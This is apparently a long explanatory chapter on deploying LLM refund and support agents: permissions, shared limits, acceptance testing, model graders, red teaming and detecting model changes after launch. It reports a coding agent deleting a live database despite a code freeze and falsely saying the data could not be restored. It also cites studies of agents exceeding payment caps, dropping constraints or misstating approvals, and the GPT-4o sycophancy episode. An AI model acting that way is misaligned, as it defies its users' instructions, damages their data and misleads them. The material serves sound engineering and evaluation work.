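In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the system, and had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

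Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion should never have been possible. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything.

The freeze was a clear instruction, and the agent didn't follow it. But the agent's permissions were also part of the specification, and they conflicted with the freeze because they still allowed it to delete live data. If someone had withdrawn its write access during the freeze, a request to delete the database would have produced an error message. Lemkin published the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence about the cause because the model generated that text when someone asked for an explanation.

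Even specialists get access limits wrong: in 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let their models reach the systems of real organisations.

#### Permissions for the refund desk

The easiest way to connect the refund assistant is to give it the same login as a clerk. A clerk can open any customer's record, change bank details and reverse old payments. The company trusts clerks not to do these things without a reason, but doesn't state this as a requirement. If a passenger types someone else's booking reference, a clerk may notice that the names don't match. An assistant with the clerk's login might read out the other person's journey and the assistance they booked.

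The assistant needs to read the booking of a passenger whose identity the system has verified, read the service record and request a credit. It doesn't need to edit or delete anything. The principle of least privilege also applies here, and it works best when the company lists the few permitted actions instead of listing every forbidden one.

A software limit also has to cover everything the assistant can give a customer, not just what it gives through one tool. Suppose the credit tool enforces a limit of £50 per customer, but the assistant can also send travel vouchers and upgrade tickets. A customer could receive £50 in credit and a £40 voucher, and every check would pass. Similarly, if a clerk has to approve any payment above £30, the assistant could make two payments of £29 without approval unless the software adds them up.

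Limits can be looser for actions that the company can reverse. A mistaken credit does little harm if the company can cancel it within a day, but the company may not be able to recover money that has reached a bank account. A short delay before payment gives it time to find some errors, though it also makes honest passengers wait.

### Several agents and one limit

The rail company later adds a complaints agent, also built on a language model. As a precaution, the company lowers each agent's limit to £30. A passenger asks the refund agent for money and gets £30, then complains to the complaints agent about the same journey and gets another £30. Neither agent has exceeded its limit, but the company has paid £60 to a customer whose cap is £50.

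In general, separate limits guarantee that the total stays within a shared cap only if they add up to no more than the cap. The company has several ways to fix limits that add up to more.

| Arrangement | Most the passenger can receive | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £30 each, no shared record | £60 | Breaks the cap |
| £25 each, no shared record | £50 | A valid £40 refund needs two conversations |
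| Shared balance that each agent checks before paying | Usually £50 | Both may check before either has paid |
| Payment software checks and reduces the balance in one step | £50 | Every way of paying has to use it |

With the last arrangement, the refund agent pays £30 and the complaints agent can then pay at most £20, even if both requests arrive at the same moment.

#### What happened with a $40 cap

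Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built a very similar case to find out how often agents would break a shared limit. Five agents, covering support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation, dealt in turn with one customer over a simulated quarter. Each could pay the customer only once, up to $20 without approval. Company policy capped the total at $40. The agents could search the employee handbook, which stated the cap, and look up earlier payments, but no software enforced the cap.

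Ten models each played all the agents in six runs. In 47 of the 60 runs (78.3%), at least two agents made individually permitted payments that together exceeded the cap. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol each exceeded the cap in two of their six runs, while five other models exceeded it in all six. Six runs per model are too few to establish an exact ranking.

Missing information explains only part of this. In 68.8% of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap in any way, the agent whose payment crossed it already had the previous total. Only 12.5% of the agents that crossed the cap had searched the policy, and only one explicitly mentioned the cap. In one run, the first three payments came to exactly $40. The billing agent looked up the total and paid another $10. The service-recovery agent then saw the $50 total and paid $15, bringing it to $65.

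This was both misspecification and non-compliance under the definitions used here. The agents could have found the rule and didn't follow it, but the simulated company had put a shared limit in a handbook and individual limits in the payment process, and had given the agents reasons not to look. Checking past payments took six simulated minutes, when the target for closing a ticket was between six and ten. Customer satisfaction scores, which counted towards some agents' targets, rose when the customer received enough money. Under stronger performance pressure, violations rose from 21 of 30 runs to 26 of 30.

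Because of these conditions, and because the simulated customer didn't mention earlier payments, 78.3% isn't an estimate for real companies. But each condition is familiar in real service centres, and even mild pressure produced violations in 70% of runs.

#### What got lost between agents

Ma and colleagues also tested four other ways an organisation's rules can fail between agents. Three of them have close parallels at a refund desk.

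| Test | Failure | Frequency | Refund-desk parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six agents passed on a manager's tentative support for a discount | The final email misstated whether anyone had approved it or requested approval | 38 of 150 runs | "Probably fine if she sends a certificate" becomes "approved" |
| An assistant asked a specialist with wider access for information | Restricted information reached an employee who wasn't entitled to it | 70 of 90 runs | A passenger sees an internal fraud note |
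| An agent chose who would review a contract | It bypassed the only reviewer with access to company policy | 149 of 240 runs | A disability claim goes to an agent without the exception rules |

In the discount test, 137 of the 146 first summaries the researchers could assess had already dropped the manager's uncertainty. Adding more approval fields to the customer record didn't help. With the extra fields, 12 of 30 emails were wrong, compared with nine of 30 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. In the test of restricted information, the specialist agents could send questions back to the assistant and did so in six runs, but they never asked what the employee was allowed to see.

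#### Repairing the workflow

Ma and colleagues then had one AI agent diagnose each failure from the records, a second change the workflow and a third review the change. The agents were not allowed to replace the model, simplify the task or alter the scoring. After the repair, the cap held in all 20 new runs. Across the five kinds of failure, the original problem recurred in three of 100 runs, all three in the discount test. Passing the employee's own permissions with each request stopped every unauthorised disclosure, and all 20 employees still got an answer.

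The retests used one model, and there was no matching set of 20 runs before the repair. Even so, the result on the cap is unlikely to be luck. If the true rate of violations without the repair were one in three, as for the best models in the main experiment, 20 clean runs in a row would happen about once in 3,300 attempts.

The repair's drawbacks are harder to judge, because the main results for this test show only that the totals stayed within $40, which would also be true if the agent never paid anyone. A company that tries this should therefore count valid claims that went unpaid as well as the total it paid out. New audits of the repaired workflows also raised 30 further findings, about half on related risks and most of the rest on operational faults.

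#### Agents that work for someone else

Passengers may soon send their own AI agents to claim refunds, and these agents will act for the passenger rather than the company. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for separate people or organisations. When one agent delegated part of a task, it frequently dropped or altered a constraint, such as a price ceiling or a requirement for approval. The researchers also found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

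A passenger's agent might tell the refund agent that the 9.15 train was cancelled when it wasn't, either by mistake or to get money. On this evidence, the refund agent probably won't check the claim unless its workflow requires it. The company can have the payment software look up the cancellation itself. Shekkizhar and colleagues built their scenarios to reveal such failures, so their results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

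### How many multi-agent failures are specification errors?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which many later papers rely on, examined seven popular multi-agent systems and sorted their failures into 14 types, a scheme known as MAST. The current version covers 1,642 records of benchmark tasks, which a language model labelled. Of the failures, 44.2% fell into the group called system design, 32.3% into misalignment between agents and 23.5% into checking the result.

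*LumiMAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring such systems, calls the first group "Specification Issues". Despite this name, the group's contents don't support the conclusion that 44% of failures come from bad specifications.

| Failure in the system design group | Share of all failures | What it probably is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% | Non-compliance, unless the requirement was unclear |
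| Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5% | The same |
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Mostly faulty execution |
| Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% | Faulty execution or a memory limit |
| Not recognising that the task is finished | 12.4% | A missing stopping rule, or failure to apply one |

At least 13.3 of the 44.2 points are labelled as failures to follow an instruction. Some of those instructions may have been ambiguous, but the labels don't separate these cases. The other two groups may also contain specification errors. For example, an agent might withhold a fact from another agent because nobody told it to pass the fact on.

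The claim tends to get stronger as others repeat it. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that most failures come from specification and coordination defects rather than weaknesses in the underlying model. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, put the share at 79% and say that these systems fail "in production" at rates between 41% and 87%. The first two groups in the current version of MAST add up to 76.5%, close to 79%, but the records come from benchmark runs, not companies' live systems. A label such as "repeating steps" also doesn't show that a better model would have made the same mistake.

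Benchmarks are also a poor way to find the specification errors an adopting organisation makes. Each task comes with a fixed goal and a scoring method, so the organisation has no chance to set the wrong goal or omit an exception that only its clerks know about.

Fault reports from software projects can also miss an organisation's own specification errors. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, started with 22,848 closed reports from 21 projects and analysed the 944 that concerned multi-agent systems. The most frequent causes were problems with workflows, tool connections and memory. These are worth testing, but a rail company that forgot its disability exception wouldn't report that as a fault in the open-source software it used.

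The rail company could get a more relevant figure from its own records. Two clerks could apply the clerk check to 100 wrong decisions, this time including each agent's permissions and the messages it had received from other agents. The company would have to save the messages between agents, because the wording of a claim may change from "probably" to "approved" before it reaches the last agent.

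## Testing and signing off before launch

By now the rail company has a contract, a prompt, a set of documents and a credit tool with a limit. Before passengers use the assistant, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough. Companies usually decide this with an acceptance test. They run the system on a fixed set of cases with agreed answers, and launch it only if enough of the results are right.

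### A test set is a second specification

Each test case specifies what the company wants in one situation, so a test set is a specification and can have the same gaps as the prompt. Suppose the developer who wrote "Refuse claims made more than 28 days after the journey" also writes the tests. In one test, a passenger claims after 35 days and the expected answer is a refusal. The assistant refuses and passes. But a disability can excuse a late claim, which neither the prompt nor the test covers, and another hundred cases written from the same notes wouldn't reveal the omission.

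Generating tests automatically doesn't solve this. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a Singapore project that paired 17 organisations with specialist testing firms. One firm, Verify AI, had a language model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot. This method produces many questions with little effort, and it can show whether the chatbot answers correctly from its document. But questions written from the rail company's manual won't test the clerks' unwritten rule about line closures.

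The company's own records are a better source of test cases, though they need preparation. Changi General Hospital in Singapore had historical patient records for testing its report summaries, but people still had to annotate them afresh. At the refund desk, an old decision may have been wrong, so two clerks should agree on the right answer to each claim. The company also can't test with the claims the developer used to try out the prompt, because he has already adjusted the prompt to suit them.

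Every exception needs its own test cases, as does every item on the list of unacceptable outcomes. People outside the project should write more test cases. Complaints staff, station staff and a disability charity would each think of situations that the developer wouldn't, especially if they write their cases before reading the prompt. Outside testers also need local knowledge. The chatbot firm Fourtitude gave its tester a set of examples on Malaysian religious and cultural sensitivities, and this made the tests more relevant, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025).

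The company should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because a team that has already announced a launch date is likely to find a score such as 93% acceptable. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also advises setting thresholds before testing. It says that no single threshold suits every application, since a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than one that answers general enquiries.

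Ordinary claims and exceptions need separate scores because a single overall score would hide failures on exceptions. The company also needs to measure wrong refusals, not just wrong payments. Changi Airport's chatbot test similarly measured the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose the assistant answers 200 representative test conversations and gets them all right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^200. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is

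p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is just under 1.5%. (For a test of n cases with no errors, 3/n is a good approximation of this bound.) At 50,000 conversations a month, the company therefore can't rule out about 740 wrong answers a month.

The tests are much less informative about exceptions. Exceptions make up 2% of conversations, so about four of the 200 tests will involve one. An assistant that fails 30% of exceptions gets all four right with probability 0.7^4 = 0.24. The number of exceptions in a random sample varies, and allowing for that raises the probability of getting them all right to 0.30.

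| Clean test | 95% upper bound | Wrong answers a month at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 representative conversations | 1.5% of all conversations | 740 |
| The 4 exceptions among them | 53% of exceptions | 530 |
| 100 exceptions | 3% of exceptions | 30 |
| 300 exceptions | 1% of exceptions | 10 |

An assistant that fails 30% of exception cases would make about 30 errors in a test of 100, so it has practically no chance of passing without an error. Even if the company allows up to five errors, an assistant with a true failure rate of 10% passes only about 6% of the time, while one with a rate of 2% passes about 98% of the time.

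The 100 cases need to cover each kind of exception. If only five of them concern line closures, an assistant that gets 30% of closure claims wrong still has a 17% chance of passing all five. With 20 closure cases, the chance is below 0.1%.

Each case also needs several runs, since a model can answer the same message differently each time. An assistant that mishandles a case one time in five will pass a single run 80% of the time, but five in a row only 33% of the time.

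Professional testers can get this arithmetic wrong too. In a guest article in the Singapore report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts will catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. The larger number strengthens the article's main argument that testing huge numbers of random prompts is impractical and that testers should deliberately create unusual cases.

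### Using a model as the grader

Many companies use a model grader, a language model that judges another model's answers against a criterion, because a clerk would take 50 hours to check a thousand test answers.

Overall agreement with people is a poor way to check such a grader. If 40 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, a grader that passes everything agrees with the clerks 96% of the time. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, use two more informative measures. Coverage is the share of bad answers that the grader fails, and the false failure rate is the share of good answers that it fails. With 80% coverage and a false failure rate of 5%, the grader would catch 32 of the 40 wrong answers, miss eight, and wrongly fail 48 good ones. A clerk could check the 80 failed answers in four hours. She should also read a sample of the passed answers, since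 the eight misses are among them.

The company should calculate both measures for each criterion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* found that graders' reliability on one dataset ranged from 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity, but only from 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. More detailed grading instructions made the results depend less on the prompt's wording.

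A more worrying possibility is that the criterion has little effect on the grader's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations with their grading criteria and had a model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. The conversation and the answer stayed the same, so the verdict should have flipped, but it did so for only 16.8% of answers written by one model (Gemma) and 32.2% of answers by another (Llama). These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because an answer that never mentions a drug correctly fails both "says the drug is safe" and "says the drug is unsafe", and the small model that wrote the reversed criteria may have made mistakes. The rail company could easily run the same test by giving its grader the rule "refuse late claims even if a disability caused the delay" and checking whether the verdicts change.

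Yang and colleagues warn that graders can also favour answers from models in their own family. PwC, a consultancy that sells testing tools, lists the same risk in the Singapore report but says it hasn't observed it in its own assessments. Using a grader from a different vendor is a simple precaution, but a second model grader is a poor substitute for the clerks. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that graders can agree with one another while diverging from human judgment, for instance by all scoring fluent answers above accurate ones.

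The New Zealand Government's *Humanising the machine* describes a government team that sensibly split its grading between a model and people. The model graded tone and plain language using eight true-or-false statements, and the team compared its marks with human scores. People judged whether an answer was complete and met the user's need, which the team found faster than using a model. At the refund desk, the decision to pay or refuse needs no model grader, because a program can compare it with the agreed answer.

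### Reviewers change their criteria as they grade

Checking a grader against people assumes that the people know what they want. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners evaluate a prompt that extracted names from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but often worked these out by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

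Some of the changes were improvements, but others were concessions. Two participants began with a rule that every extracted name must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke the rule, they wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. One of the two also marked down some outputs despite thinking they were fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The study was small, its sessions lasted about an hour, and the task wasn't the participants' own. Experienced refund clerks probably have firmer views. But a later paper, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), also reports that human evaluators' judgments drifted over three rounds, and that they rewarded dense answers with many references whether or not the references were credible. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which builds on the work of Shankar and colleagues, argues that reviewers also need to compare answers with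 different scores to find out which criteria separate them.

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, published labels from a pilot in which annotators judged whether chatbots had broken their rules. Of the clear verdicts, 29% were violations before calibration, compared with 18% in the calibrated set. The calibrated set is less than half the size of the earlier one, so the two may not cover the same conversations, but a difference this large could easily change whether a system passes.

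Criteria drift conflicts with the advice to fix the pass mark beforehand. A reasonable compromise is to grade in two rounds. In the first, the clerks grade perhaps 50 answers and revise their criteria as much as they like. They might discover that a "full explanation" has to include how to appeal. The company then fixes the criteria and the pass mark, and the clerks grade answers that nobody has seen. If someone wants to relax a criterion after that, a person outside the project should have to approve the change, since they may want it only because the assistant keeps failing.

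### What testers learned in Singapore

The Global AI Assurance Pilot ran from February to May 2025 under the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA. Its 17 applications included customer chatbots, a medical summariser and an anti-money-laundering assistant, and 16 outside firms served as testers. The organisers wanted to learn how companies test whole applications, since most published work covers only tests of the underlying models.

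AI Verify Foundation found that 13 of the 17 pairs had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. Few used public benchmarks, except to check for offensive or dangerous content. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Testers used model graders and human reviewers in 13 or 14 projects each (the report's text and table swap the two figures). Companies also underestimated how much time their own experts would have to spend.

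Several of the lessons apply to the refund desk. An average can hide a failing group. AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) reports that safeguards that passed in English could fail in Chinese. A standard measure can also weight facts wrongly. For example, a general score for summaries might treat every claim in a colonoscopy report equally, although an error in the number of polyps could make the whole summary useless.

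At Changi General Hospital, the tester checked intermediate steps as well as the final recommendation. It compared the facts the model had extracted with facts a doctor had confirmed, then ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines. The rail company could do the same by checking the delay and travel date separately from the refund. If the assistant read "4 May" as "5 April", the company would know that the refund rule wasn't at fault.

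The pilot can't show how well any of this worked. The organisers chose not to ask for the test results, so the report doesn't include how many faults the testers found or whether the applications did better afterwards. Many of the lessons come from firms that sell testing. Of the 17 applications, 16 were already in use, seven of them in beta or with selected users, so most were tested after launch.

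The programme has continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026), and Singapore had announced an accreditation scheme for testers. Accreditation may help buyers find a competent firm, but the company will still have to tell the firm about the disability exception.

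### Attacks, shadow running and staged release

A fixed test set contains only situations that somebody thought of. Companies have three common ways to go beyond it.

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or programs try to make the system break its rules. A tester might claim to be a supervisor, invent an earlier promise or ask for the same credit in several ways. In shadow running, clerks handle real claims as usual while the assistant drafts a decision on each one that nobody sends. In a staged release, the assistant answers a small share of passengers, and the company increases it if the results are good.

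| Method | What it can find | Main cost | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial testing | Ways to get money or private data by deception | Specialist time, though programs can generate thousands of attacks | How often honest passengers get wrong answers |
| Shadow running | Disagreements with clerks on real claims, including exceptions nobody listed | Clerks still do all the work and must review disagreements | How passengers respond to the assistant; errors that clerks share |
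| Staged release | Problems in complete conversations with real passengers | Errors harm real people | Rare cases, while the share is small; complaints that arrive late |

NIST's pilot shows how much the choice of test method can matter. NIST tested applications with fixed prompts, red teamers, and field testers who carried out everyday tasks. Expert annotators then rated the conversations. In these example scores, 10 is the highest risk, and only figures in the same row can be compared.

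| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| TV guide that avoids spoilers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

The travel planner looked much safer when tested with fixed prompts than when tested by people, while the meal planner looked more dangerous. Each task had only three to eight fixed prompts, so a few unusual ones could explain these differences. That is a reason to distrust a short list of prompts, but it doesn't show that fixed tests are worse in general.

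For the refund desk, shadow running is probably the best value. Two weeks would cover about 25,000 conversations and 500 exceptions without exposing any passenger to an error. If the assistant and the clerk disagree on 6% of claims, reviewing the 1,500 disagreements would take 75 hours. The clerks shouldn't see the assistant's draft before they decide, or they may simply accept it. The method works less well for long conversations, because the passenger answers the clerk's questions, not the ones the assistant would have asked.

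A staged release can then test complete conversations, but the first stage may reveal less than people expect. At 1% of passengers, the assistant handles about 125 conversations a week, of which two or three are exceptions. Even if it fails 30% of exceptions, the company has a 47% chance of seeing no such failure that week. At 10% of passengers, the company would see several failures, but the assistant would be wrongly refusing real passengers. Each stage needs to last long enough for complaints to arrive, and a stage without a major disruption does not test the disruption rules.

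The company could also stage the release by risk, starting with small, straightforward claims and adding disability claims last. Google and three Singapore government agencies did something related when they tested agents that operate computers. They chose three uses with different levels of risk for a trial of about four months, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents*.

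### Why a pilot looks better than later service

Many companies begin with a pilot among volunteers, who tend to be comfortable with the technology and patient when it misunderstands them. A passenger who is stranded at midnight or finds typing difficult is less likely to sign up. The project team also watches a pilot closely, corrects bad answers before they do harm and changes the prompt the same afternoon. And passengers haven't had time to learn what to say to get a refund.

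Suppose the assistant gets 1% of ordinary claims and 30% of exceptions wrong, both in the pilot and after launch. Only 0.5% of the volunteers' claims are exceptions. During the pilot, a clerk reads every answer before it goes out and catches 80% of the errors. After launch, she reads 2% of answers and catches the same share of errors in those.

| | Pilot | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exceptions | 0.5% of claims | 2% of claims |
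| Wrong answers by the assistant | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Wrong answers that reach passengers | 0.23% | 1.55% |

Based on the pilot, the company would expect about 115 wrong answers to reach passengers each month, but nearly 780 would. The assistant is as good as before. Most of the difference comes from the clerk, whose work made the assistant look better than it was.

The company can correct for the mix of passengers by measuring the error rate separately for ordinary claims and exceptions, then weighting the two rates 98 to 2. To correct for the extra attention, it should record the assistant's answers before clerks change them, and use the error rate in those answers when deciding whether to launch. It could also run the last few weeks of the pilot with only the staff who will be there after launch, though passengers may then receive more wrong answers.

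## Running the system after launch

Suppose the rail company's assistant gets 5% of exception claims wrong at launch and 25% wrong by the autumn. Wrong decisions would rise from about 50 a month to about 250. This can happen without anyone at the company making an obvious mistake. Staff may edit one part of the specification without seeing how it affects another, people may start using the assistant for other things, or the vendor may change the model.

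### Changes in the company and in how people use the assistant

Anyone with access to the system prompt can edit it in a minute. After a complaint about long replies, a developer might add "Keep refusals short" and bring back the conflict over refusals that the company had already fixed. The company also needs to control who can edit the prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt for Grok reached users of X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees.

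Policies also change without anyone updating the documents, as with the old 60-minute threshold, and the company's tests can go out of date in the same way. If nobody updates the agreed answers after the threshold falls to 30 minutes, the assistant will fail a test for paying a valid claim.

Passengers also make new kinds of requests. A new night train might lead to claims for missed breakfasts, which no refund rule covers. The mix of familiar requests can change too. If a week of storms raises the share of exceptions from 2% to 20%, the assistant handles 2,500 of them instead of 250. If it still gets 5% of them wrong, it makes 125 errors instead of 12 or 13.

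People sometimes start using a tool in a way that nobody approved. For example, station staff might enter claims for passengers who have no phone, all from the station's own account. The software would treat the station as one customer and stop paying once the credits reached £50. Later passengers would get no refund, even though the cap was correct for the use the company had planned.

### What vendors have disclosed about their own changes

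On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) suggests that several changes combined to cause this, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. Within two days of the full release, user feedback and other signals made the problem clear. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this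 use hadn't been a primary focus. The tests had therefore not kept up with changes in the model or in how people used it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse. One bug sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic began investigating late that month. On 12 September, it announced in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

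Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

A comparable account from 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers three changes to the company's coding product. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. A bug then made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful. The third change was a new line in the system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic tested that line for several weeks without finding a problem. After users complained, it ran a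 broader set of tests with individual lines removed, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance when the word limit was in place. The refund prompt has almost the same limit.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | At least 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
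| Fault in how Claude chose words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | About 9 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code discarding its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

These are the vendors' own accounts, and outsiders can't check some of what they say, such as Anthropic's assurance that it never deliberately lowers quality. But both companies admit that user reports helped reveal faults their tests had missed. The rail company can't count on such reports. Millions of people may notice that a model has become forgetful or flattering, but only about 1,000 of its passengers a month make an exception claim. If an update affects only those claims, the vendor will probably never hear about it.

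Many notices are much less informative. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a third-party copy of an OpenAI status notice, contains three short entries from May 2026. They mention reports of worse performance for some users and a mitigation, but no cause.

A vendor can also retire a model. OpenAI restored older models to ChatGPT after a troubled launch of GPT-5, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. Part of the router, the software that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers each request, failed for much of a day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in the words of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A business customer can't assume that a vendor will reverse a retirement. It needs to use the notice period in its contract to test a replacement, which may need different instructions.

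### Testing whether the model has changed

A model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI has included a code, called a system fingerprint, with some replies to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 of these codes from identical requests to six model names over two months. Even the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. The codes change often and may reflect changes in hardware or serving software, so a new code isn't reliable evidence that the model's answers have changed.

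Comparing the model's answers is more informative. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected several replies to each of a set of prompts from a reference model and from the service under test. They then counted the positions at which two replies had the same token (a word or part of a word). Suppose two replies from the reference share 20 tokens on average, two from the service also share 20, but one from each share only 14. The measure of difference is

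20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12.

If the two models were the same, the score would be close to zero. To find out whether a score of 12 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates the score each time. If hardly any shuffles give 12 or more, the model has probably changed.

With ten replies per prompt, this test detected altered models about 77% of the time (the median across several alterations). In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results when a provider stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. For smaller models, the detection rate was usually near 5%, about the same as a standard test's false-alarm rate. Differences in serving software could also make the same model look like a different one.

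Cost also makes continuous checking difficult. One project that ran a standard benchmark on five services stopped after 40 days because of the expense. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team developed a cheaper test, which sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The team monitored 189 services for more than four months and estimated that each service from the provider Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year on average, and each from Chutes about 0.8 times. However, only 23% of the services the team could reach through the OpenRouter marketplace return these probabilities.

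*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using prompts on which it is almost evenly split between two next tokens. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts produce the same first token each time they are repeated, but with these prompts the first token varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which one token appears every time.

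Their procedure takes three replies to each of five such prompts. If an unchanged model is exactly split, it gives three matching replies to one prompt with probability 1/4, and to all five with probability (1/4)^5, about one in 1,000. Hourly checks would still produce this result eight or nine times a year by chance, so one such result isn't enough evidence that the model has changed. The researchers themselves checked daily and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found changes in eight of 53 services over 23 days. In one case, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one, as its public changelog confirmed. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 a year for each service.

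A test this sensitive can also react to legitimate settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the harder case in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It scores how unlikely each reply is under the claimed model, adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, and counts the replies that remain unusual. When 10% of requests went to a substitute, the test detected it from 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In another setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected it. The false alarm rate stayed below 7% on all 26 services in the main comparison that ran the claimed model. The method requires a copy of the claimed model, so a customer of a closed model can't use it.

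These tests don't show whether refund decisions have got worse. They can also miss changes outside the model, such as the 2026 faults in Claude Code, which didn't affect Anthropic's underlying interface. A persistent alarm is a good reason for the rail company to rerun its own refund tests, but the absence of an alarm doesn't justify skipping them.

### Failures that produce no error message

Ordinary software often produces an error message when something goes wrong, such as when the credit tool is offline. But when the assistant politely refuses a valid disability claim, every component reports success, so the company gets no error message.

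Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, makes the strongest claim about such failures, arguing that disorder inevitably grows in agent systems without strict external controls. The paper reports more than 40,000 controlled trials. In one set of more than 200 consecutive sessions, agents' adherence to established rules fell from 94% in the first ten sessions to 61% near the end. In another experiment, data consistency fell from 87.4% after two steps to 23.5% after ten.

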